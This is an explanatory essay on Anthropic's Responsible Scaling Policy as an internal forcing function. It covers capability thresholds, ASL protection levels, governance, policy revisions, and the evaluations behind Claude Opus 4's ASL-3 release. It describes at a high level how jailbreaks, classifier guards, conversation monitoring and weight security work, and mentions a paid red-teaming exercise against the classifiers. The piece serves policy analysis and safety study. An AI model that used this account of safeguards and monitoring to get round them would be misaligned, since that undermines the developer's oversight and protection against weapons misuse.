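# Safety frameworks as a forcing function for security and safeguard work at AI developers

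## What is a safety framework, and what does it mean to call one a forcing function?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and the protections a model must have once it shows them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It credits the general design to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly comparable policies within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish something similar. The RSP itself is a voluntary policy that Anthropic wrote, interprets and can amend.

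When Anthropic was drafting its safety policy in 2023, AI models were chat programs, and the risks that worried the company most were those of models nobody had built yet. Rules strict enough for those later models would have been pointless for the current ones, so Anthropic made its commitments conditional. As Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the policy's third version, the principle was if-then: if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

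### One commitment, step by step

Under the second major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), if a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a biological weapon and use it, Anthropic must have stronger protections against misuse and theft in operation before releasing the model. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, and the same condition covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that few people have the skill to build a biological weapon today, a model that supplied the skill would add many more, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

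The level of ability in the "if" half is a capability threshold. Anthropic has to test whether a model has reached it, and the 2024 text laid out how. Staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. That meant either four times the effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms) or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. If so, staff did a full assessment and had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even with enhancements that a moderately resourced outsider could add later. If they could not, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

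That last rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which proved important. Anthropic wrote that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. It put the protections in place as a precaution.

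### Levels of protection

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline that every Claude model had to meet in 2024: published documentation for each model, training to refuse harmful requests, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is the level required at the biological weapons threshold. Its protections are meant to stop misuse by people with fairly modest resources and expertise, and theft by most attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it better understood the models that would need them.

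Each level has a deployment standard, which concerns what people can do with a model through Anthropic's own products, and a security standard, which concerns whether anyone can steal the model. A threshold does not always require both. In the 2024 policy, a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher would have required at least ASL-3 security, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

The main problem on the deployment side is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gives answers its developer trained it to withhold. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works reliably across many questions, so a person who finds one can use it to get help with a whole project or share it with others. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy page described four layers of defence planned for ASL-3. Access controls would vary by user. Classifier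 guards, separate models that screen prompts and answers, would block dangerous content in real time. In a slower monitoring step, a small model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would then patch any jailbreak that got through and retrain the classifiers on it.

These safeguards do not help if someone steals the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and are in practice the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the classifiers, monitoring or account controls, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it cannot recall a copied file. The planned security controls were therefore meant to protect the weights themselves. Several people would have to approve access to them, only trusted software could run on staff computers, and decoy files posing as weights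 would help to expose intruders.

How much security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1, which covers amateurs, to SL5, which covers the most capable states, and considers SL5 "currently not possible". Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sits well below SL5, and in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it further by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic's argument, recorded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that its weapons scenario involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people permanent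 access to an unguarded model.

### Who runs the policy

Responsibility inside Anthropic falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member. Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first to hold the post. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over with the October 2024 version, according to the news site AI Productivity. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models based on the risk assessments, reviews major contracts, decides what unclear passages mean, and receives reports of breaches. The officer must also ensure that the work gets enough resources, the duty that most directly affects whether protections are ready on time.

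The chief executive, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the officer. The Trust is a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar dangers. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, after it consults the Trust. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

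So the people who would have to hold back a model are mostly the people who would bear the commercial cost of doing so. Any account of the RSP as a discipline on Anthropic has to reckon with that, and with how often the text has changed. The changelog records eight revisions in under three years:

- **Version 1.0, 19 September 2023.** The original policy, with safety levels that referred to models as well as to protections.
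- **Version 2.0, 15 October 2024.** Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards, with outcomes to reach in place of detailed lists of ASL-3 controls.
- **Version 2.1, 31 March 2025.** A new weapons threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, and two AI research thresholds in place of one.
- **Version 2.2, 14 May 2025.** The narrower ASL-3 security standard, in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3.
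- **Version 3.0, 24 February 2026.** A complete rewrite, which introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of dated safety goals) and regular Risk Reports.
- **Version 3.1, 2 April 2026.** A clearer AI research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not oblige it to.
- **Version 3.2, 29 April 2026.** Powers for the Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
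- **Version 3.3, 26 May 2026.** A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July 2026.** Another revision of the AI research threshold, and a smaller guaranteed readership inside the company for unredacted Risk Reports.

Version 3.4 appears to be in force. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) found that in mid-November Anthropic's policy page had nothing newer than the August Risk Report.

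By the time Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it had come to think that the higher levels of protection would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still uses the ASL labels, but only for protections it already has.

The AI research threshold has needed the most revision, and it shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold has been met. In its current form, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling means two ordinary years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a doubled year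 would multiply it by about 81. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, evaluators who had seen unpublished data thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been met. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had already admitted to investors that it had once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. If a company waits until it knows it has met a threshold before starting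 work, and it finds out late, it will have less time than it planned for.

### The forcing function

A forcing function is an arrangement that makes an organisation do work it might otherwise delay, by attaching a visible consequence to not doing it. For example, a researcher who promises to present her results at a conference in June has set one up for herself. The analysis was already worth doing, but now it has a deadline, and an audience will notice if she has nothing to show.

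Anthropic has used the term for its own policy. Its February 2026 announcement lists the ways the company had expected the RSP to do good, and "an internal forcing function" comes first, ahead of the hopes that other developers would copy the policy, that thresholds would help build agreement about risk, and that governments would eventually step in. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped the policy "would compel us to treat important safeguards as requirements", so that it could not train or launch a new model without them. In the current policy, Anthropic explains that safety work needs such a push because it takes collaboration, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and ...". The Roadmap is meant to provide the same push with a milder penalty, since its goals are not binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis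 by the research centre GovAI, quotes Anthropic as saying that missing one would "reflect poorly".

After two and a half years, Anthropic judged that the RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". This judgment combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Calling a safety framework a forcing function can mean that managers gave security and safeguard work more people and money, or moved it ahead of other projects, because the framework made that work a condition of launching. Hiring records, budgets, dated plans, or a launch delayed until the work was done could help show whether this happened, but most of that evidence is internal to the company.

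Calling a safety framework a forcing function can also mean that it led the developer to build protections. Anthropic, for example, says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. Outsiders can partly check this kind of claim by attacking a classifier to see whether it holds up, but the controls around model weights are much harder for them to test. A protection that appears after a commitment may also have been built mostly for other reasons, so dates alone don't show that the commitment led to it.

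The strongest claim is that Anthropic would not have built the protections without the framework, or would have built them later or worse. But the company had many other reasons to act. Its weights are among its most valuable property, business customers ask about security, and an attack traced to Claude would be a disaster for it regardless of its policy. Other developers have also put classifiers on biological weapons content, but several of them have frameworks too, so the comparison gives limited evidence of what Anthropic would have done without one.

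Anthropic does not think every piece of safety work needs a public commitment. A May 2026 entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* discusses how long the company keeps customers' data, which affects how well it can detect misuse. Anthropic had a major project under way to improve these practices, and it decided against setting a new dated goal because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

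## How could a written commitment make safeguards arrive sooner?

A company that fully intends to protect its models can still do it late, because safeguards take staff time now, the danger they guard against may lie in a model that nobody has trained yet, and there is nearly always more pressing work. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026) that safety and revenue seldom conflicted in the early years because business customers want reliable models. Now that models' abilities are growing so quickly, she said, "the tension is about time".

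Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 with the RSP as his main job, gives the fullest explanation of how a written policy could change when safeguards arrive. His February 2026 account starts from the expectation that a company will probably try hard to put certain protections in place if it has said publicly that training a model with some ability would be unsafe without them.

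### From a published target to a finished safeguard

METR argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that adopting such a policy forces a developer to move from general caution to specific positions, which show which tests and protections are most urgent. It also obliges the developer "to succeed at these protective measures" if it wants to keep building more capable models. Nick Joseph, who ran pre-training at Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that what mattered was whether the company had succeeded, regardless of how much it had spent or how hard it had tried.

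The if-then form also lets people agree on a response early. Someone who thinks dangerous models are ten years away gives up very little by accepting a rule that applies only when tests show danger. METR hoped that such people would support these policies alongside others who wanted a halt to AI development. If the danger appears in two years, the sceptic has already accepted the response, so people don't have to argue about it while a launch is waiting.

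Publishing the target creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the goal and knows that everyone else knows it. Karnofsky thinks this gave the RSP most of its force inside Anthropic. Staff knew that the goal was public and that leadership backed it, so anyone who endangered it through action or inaction met resistance and risked having the matter escalated to management.

A written commitment means the safeguards team has less persuading to do. An engineer whose job is to keep Claude fast and cheap may think the weapons risk is exaggerated. With a policy, the team can point to a standard the company has adopted instead of having to change that engineer's mind, and then the next engineer's. The policy also limits what people can demand in the name of safety. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of annotated excerpts from a 2024 discussion among the founders, Daniela Amodei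 said that nobody should be able to block a project, or push one through, just by using the word "safety". She wanted every employee to know the policy well enough to notice a problem, as a factory worker would notice a seat belt that did not fasten.

A written commitment creates friction only if someone applies it. The Responsible Scaling Officer hears about decisions across the company that could weaken the protections, and meets regularly with staff from many departments. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised teams on what the ASL-3 commitments required.

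Until February 2026, missing the target could in principle force Anthropic to postpone a release. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that safety teams were "under the same pressure as our product teams", because unfinished safeguards would hold up the company's revenue. About once a week, someone on one of those teams asked him when ASL-3 would arrive. He explained that the hard part for them was having a deadline set by a model's capability, with no date attached.

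That uncertainty is a reason to start early. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and the company estimates a 30% chance that a model will reach the threshold within nine months and a 45% chance within a year. A team that starts today has a 30% chance of being late. If it spends three months on something else first, the chance rises to 45%. Because being late could delay a launch, those 15 percentage points are a business risk, which managers already know how to plan around. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in *Anthropic leadership conversation* that the RSP was a way "to make safety a product requirement, part of the product planning process".

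Anthropic also tried to gain time through the design of its tests. Joseph described warning evaluations that a model should trip well before it had the abilities that worried the company. The time gained depended on the gap between the warning and those abilities, and he said that a gap of one week's training would be "really scary".

A company that misses its commitment may also be embarrassed. Karnofsky says this was enough for the original design to work, since companies work to avoid falling short of a standard they have publicly linked to safe development. Anthropic's commitment did get press attention. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Perrigo reminded *TIME* readers of the company's 2023 pledge to withhold certain models until safeguards were ready, and called the launch the policy's "first real test" in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

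### Why coordination is the hard part

Karnofsky's best example is Claude's resistance to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level without something very like the RSP. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he attributes much of the result to coordination among people who do not normally work together. Besides inventing a good classifier, the company had to:

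- build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers;
- make those systems run smoothly and cheaply with classifiers that were still strong enough;
- keep changing the production systems as the classifiers changed;
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked;
- decide which customers should get exemptions;
- work with the partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms, so that they ran the same classifiers under the same basic rules.

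The people who do security and safeguard work report to different managers and have other priorities, and some of them doubt the danger. A failure in one place can make the safeguards everywhere else ineffective. For example, an attacker who finds a partner platform without classifiers does not need to defeat the classifiers on Anthropic's own platform.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six tasks has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all six are ready is then about 26%. If each task has a 95% chance, the figure is about 74%. If the company makes one task certain and leaves the other five at 80%, the total rises only to 33%. Giving more money and talent only to the classifier researchers would therefore achieve little, because most of the risk lies with teams for whom the classifier is a side issue. To be 90% sure of all six, the company would need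 each at about 98%.

Real tasks are not independent. If one factor, such as the attention of senior managers, decided the outcome of all six, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of complete success would be 80%, the same as for a single task. Backing from leadership makes each task more likely to finish and also links their outcomes, so they are less likely to fail one at a time. The calculation is also too strict because it treats all failures alike, when a classifier that costs too much to run is a smaller problem than a platform without one.

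In a video conversation that Anthropic released, its founders said that without shared goals, safety staff see only safety, product staff see only the product, and every dispute goes up to leaders who know less about it than either side. One founder was pleased to have seen Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, give reasons not to ship a product yet, while safety researchers talked about making things that customers would find practical. A company's own video is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that the founders saw the RSP partly as a management tool, which fits Karnofsky's account.

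Karnofsky is not sure that jailbreak resistance on this narrow set of topics deserved all the effort it received. He claims that the policy can concentrate a company's effort, and that without it, some people would probably have cared about the problem, others wouldn't have, and the protection would have ended up weak, as often happens.

### Having to explain a weaker safeguard

Several of the six tasks never end. Customers keep asking for exemptions, and engineers keep finding ways to make classifiers cheaper or less intrusive. A launch deadline doesn't stop safeguards from eroding in this way after launch.

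Having to publish a justification can speed up work on safeguards. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found the writing useful in itself. The team had to collect information from many parts of the company, and it learned more about its weakest points and which protections mattered most to the argument. Later, when staff discussed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. They could still go ahead if they had a good enough reason.

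The effect depends on how detailed the first report is. A company that has written only that it uses classifiers can weaken them a great deal without contradicting itself, while one that has described which uses the classifiers cover and how it grants exemptions would have to explain a change. Unfortunately, having to explain changes also gives the company a reason to publish less next time. The effect also depends on the explanation being due by some date. Under its current policy, Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports every three to six months. It presents them as an extension of its May 2025 report, which it found useful for its own understanding of the risks.

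A written policy can also help employees who object. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt wanted companies to write policies partly because a policy makes it easier for people inside to object or blow the whistle. If a company has published a description of a safeguard, an employee who thinks the real one is too weak can show that it does not match the description, instead of offering only an opinion.

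### What makes a good target

Karnofsky concluded from Anthropic's experience that a target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. Other goals did worse. Staff understood the ASL-3 security standard in two ways, one achievable but not very demanding, the other demanding but unrealistic in the time available. The goals for later levels were so distant that the urgency disappeared, and the prospect of having to stop if a model reached those levels put pressure on the risk assessments. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for his personal record than for the world record.

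A goal is robustly beneficial if it still looks like a good use of effort when circumstances change. This can be hard to judge. For example, moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many topics might be better than strong resistance on a few. Strict protection of the model weights might matter less than many dull improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

If the people who have to build a protection think its target is unreasonable, they may work to satisfy the wording and lose sight of the purpose. AI researchers call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. A target can also draw staff away from work it doesn't cover. The people who do much of the RSP work are often those who care most about safety, so compliance may take time from work they consider more important. And if a rule does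 a lot of commercial harm for a small gain in safety, people may turn against safety policies in general. Dario Amodei made a similar point in *Anthropic leadership conversation* when he said that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is unsafe, because everyone will ignore the alarm when there is a fire. Another founder put the lesson as "make less promises and keep more of them".

The original RSP based its goals on what would make the risk low, whereas under Karnofsky's conditions staff choose goals they can reach, which may leave the risk high. The people who judge what is achievable are also the people who would have to do the work. Karnofsky accepts that no voluntary policy can keep the risk low, and METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. His approach makes sense as a way to get more protection than the company would otherwise build,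 but it does not establish how much protection is enough.

### Does a commitment need to be binding?

Many supporters of these policies thought they worked by requiring developers to hold back a model until it had adequate safeguards. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a developer may build more capable models only if its tests show that this is appropriate. Anthropic's founders sometimes described the policy in the same way. Dario Amodei said that the RSP would block any team that was out of line with the company's safety values. Chris Olah said that it aligned every team's incentives with safety because, without progress on safety, "we're gonna block".

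Critics accepted the reasoning but doubted the policy itself. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, the annotator wrote that both founders would be right if the RSP were stronger, and questioned whether the policy mattered to most employees as much as the founders suggested. In reply, a reader suggested asking staff what would trigger a halt, who decides, and whether the policy has ever affected their own work. The answers would directly test whether staff have the common knowledge on which Karnofsky's account depends.

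In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka complained that Anthropic's policy had no real "teeth". But he also saw a problem with a policy that binds a company instead of describing what it expects to do. If the company cannot easily take back what it writes, it will avoid writing anything that matters. He thought this was why Anthropic had left its most important decisions for later. Greenblatt answered that a company should face consequences for loosening a safety policy, and that it could label some parts as firm and others as a best guess.

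The penalty a team can expect for a late safeguard is *p* × (*q* × *C* + *E*), where *p* is the chance that a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready, *q* is the chance that leaders would then hold the model back, *C* is the harm to the company from the delay, and *E* is the harm from embarrassment. If *C* is 100 units and *E* is 5, and staff think the odds of a real delay are even, the part in brackets is 55. If they think the odds are one in fifty, it is 7, of which 5 is embarrassment. So a strict rule that nobody expects leaders to follow has about the same force as a public goal. A large *C* also gives the company a reason to decide that the threshold is still some way off. This is possible because the thresholds are hard to define, as Jared Kaplan admitted in the founders' discussion when he said it had proved surprisingly hard to say where they should be.

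In 2024, at least some staff seem to have believed that *q* was high. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he would refuse a request to train a model and ignore the RSP, and that his team would refuse him if he passed the request on. The host, Rob Wiblin, was less confident, and pointed to OpenAI, where the board had formal power but lost when staff and others wanted something different. He also noted that the RSP relied on words like "unlikely" and "substantial", which Anthropic would interpret for itself. Joseph conceded that much depended on good faith, and said that really strict requirements would need regulation.

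The rule was also never absolute. In its 2023 introduction, METR suggested a clause that would let a developer continue if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, as long as it told its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's early policy had a similar exception, which Joseph called a last resort. By 2026, the concern behind it had become a main argument against binding rules. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

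People at Anthropic have explained the RSP's effect differently. In 2024, Joseph, Olah and Dario Amodei all attributed it to the policy's power to block a launch. In 2026, Karnofsky mainly credited publicity and escalation, and doubted that the old policy had ever made staff put safeguards above every other objective. He had spent about a year arguing for the change that removed the commitment to delay, so he had a reason to play down what that commitment had contributed. But he had watched the company prepare for ASL-3, while the other three spoke before any model had triggered it. Loosening the policy took a year, which suggests that it constrained Anthropic to some extent even though the company could amend it.

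The ASL-3 work doesn't show which of them is right, because the threat of a delay and the public promise were both in place throughout. The weekly question to Joseph suggests that the threat mattered. Karnofsky concedes that embarrassment and a poor performance review are a weaker incentive than the possibility that the company would have to stop training models, and says he can't be confident that the new arrangement will work. He is betting that more specific and realistic goals will make up for the weaker incentive.

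## How did Anthropic prepare for its first ASL-3 release?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and its staff spent the next twenty months building protections for a model that did not exist yet. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, its first under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025. According to GovAI, no company had published this kind of policy before, so Anthropic could not copy another company's preparations.

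### The first year

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 20 May, described how the company had organised the work eight months in. The Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, worked with the Alignment Science team on threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and how. Those two teams also built tests with Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing, a group that looks for faults in other teams' evidence. Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety designed the ASL-3 protections. A Responsible Scaling Team coordinated all this, and every employee received quarterly updates on progress on the future protections.

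Anthropic wrote that the policy had helped it to "frame discussions around project timelines, headcount, threat models, and tradeoffs". Many teams' objectives over the previous months could be traced to the policy. The security team found the policy's threat models and targets especially useful for setting priorities and motivating the changes it needed. The security programme had taken "a surge of effort", and about 8% of employees were by then in security or related work.

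Anthropic also credited the policy with bringing up projects and dependencies that "might otherwise have taken longer to identify or gone undiscussed". It did not list them, but its account of the work contains several:

- ASL-3 security would change every part of employees' daily routines, so the security team had to spend a lot of time with researchers, finding ways to protect the weights without slowing them down.
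- The people building safeguards against misuse needed the threat modellers to tell them which kinds of misuse mattered most.
- Realistic tests of models that act on their own needed secure computing environments, which engineers had to build.
- Anthropic had promised to publish the signs that a model had outgrown ASL-3 before it did anything that required ASL-3. Staff therefore had to define part of the next level before they could use this one.

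This account is useful but limited. Anthropic gave no budget, no earlier headcount for comparison, and no example of a project that the policy had moved ahead of another. It also had a reason to present its framework as productive, since it published the post just before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, and said it was eager for more companies to adopt frameworks. But Anthropic wrote the post without the benefit of hindsight. In May 2024 it described classifiers for detecting misuse, and a rule requiring several people to approve access to the model weights, as work in progress, and both were operating a year later.

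Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 on 15 October 2024, with version 2.0 of the policy. They consisted of the four layers of defence against misuse and seventeen groups of security measures, many of them already in place. It labelled the plans non-binding and set no dates.

In the same update, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The lapse that matters most for lead time concerned the original policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", which was meant to ensure that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, because it had no technique that could predict it with confidence.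 It had relied on observation and rough estimates, so it could not tell the safeguard teams how much warning they would get.

### Protecting the next model in advance

Outside evidence suggested that the time left to prepare was getting short. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported on a test of practical virology problems from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October 2024 version, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The June version came out eleven months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. However, a good score does not show that a novice could turn the model's help into a working experiment.

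Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under the baseline ASL-2 protections because it judged the model far enough below the biological weapons threshold. But the model had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and the company expected later models to approach the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not tests had shown they were needed. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them.

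The decision also tied the safety teams' deadline to the launch of a particular product, which the rest of the company was preparing for too. Nick Joseph had described these teams struggling with a deadline that had no date. The two launches were about three months apart. That would have been very little time to start from nothing, but Anthropic had been working on classifiers and weight security for at least a year.

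As a rehearsal, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws, to invite people to attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not need them. Through this and other testing, Anthropic discovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks and found fixes for them. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the security controls and suggested important improvements. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic revised its policy to clarify which abilities would require protections beyond ASL-3. It had to rule out those abilities in any model it released under ASL-3.

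### Why Anthropic could clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4

Anthropic launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. It released Opus 4, the more capable model, under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The threshold, which Anthropic calls CBRN-3, covers models that could "significantly" help people with little technical training to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Significantly" is not defined by a number, so staff had to choose one for each test. They measured the help against what a person could have achieved with the tools available in 2023. They concentrated on biology and relied on government partners to assess chemical, nuclear and radiological risks.

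Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models divides the tests into rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is safely below the threshold, and rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it is above it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Too high a score on these removes Anthropic's evidence that the model is safe, but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

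The test closest to the threshold was a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calculated each model's uplift by dividing the average score of the group that used it by the control group's average. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk.

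| Test | Limits Anthropic had set | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8×, serious from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| SecureBio virology test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

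Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule the threshold out, and the arithmetic supports this. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. If the Opus 4 group had averaged 70%, well within that margin, the uplift would have reached the limit of 2.8. The upper limit was less useful because, with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only four. Anthropic also had an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but with groups this small any limit is imprecise.

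The other evidence about Opus 4's risk was mixed. The model passed the rule-in mark on one virology task. After questioning it for three days, Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, and several outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But it did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons knowledge questions, and every plan in the trial contained a critical failure.

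Sonnet 4's results were also not clear-cut. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, and the planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. In its favour, it seemed similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an uplift of 1.53 and which Anthropic had already cleared. The decision on both models therefore relied a good deal on comparison with earlier models, and less on the fixed limits than the policy's if-then form suggests.

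The Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, Alignment Stress Testing criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. They called ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action" because they had not established that the model had crossed the threshold and would keep testing it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

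### What later evidence showed

Anthropic wanted to know whether a model that helps on paper would also help people do laboratory work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, September 2025) reports a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. Those who had Claude did no better than those with only the internet. However, everyone did surprisingly well, so the pilot also gave little support to the idea that a lack of practical skill would stop novices. Eight people are too few to settle either point, and Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

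Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. From late June to late August 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions using harmless materials to work on five tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

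Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the work. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group tended to do better on finer measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

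Even the top of that range is below 2.8. If Anthropic had had this result in May 2025, it would have been weak evidence that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst-case estimate. The funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the companies' favour.

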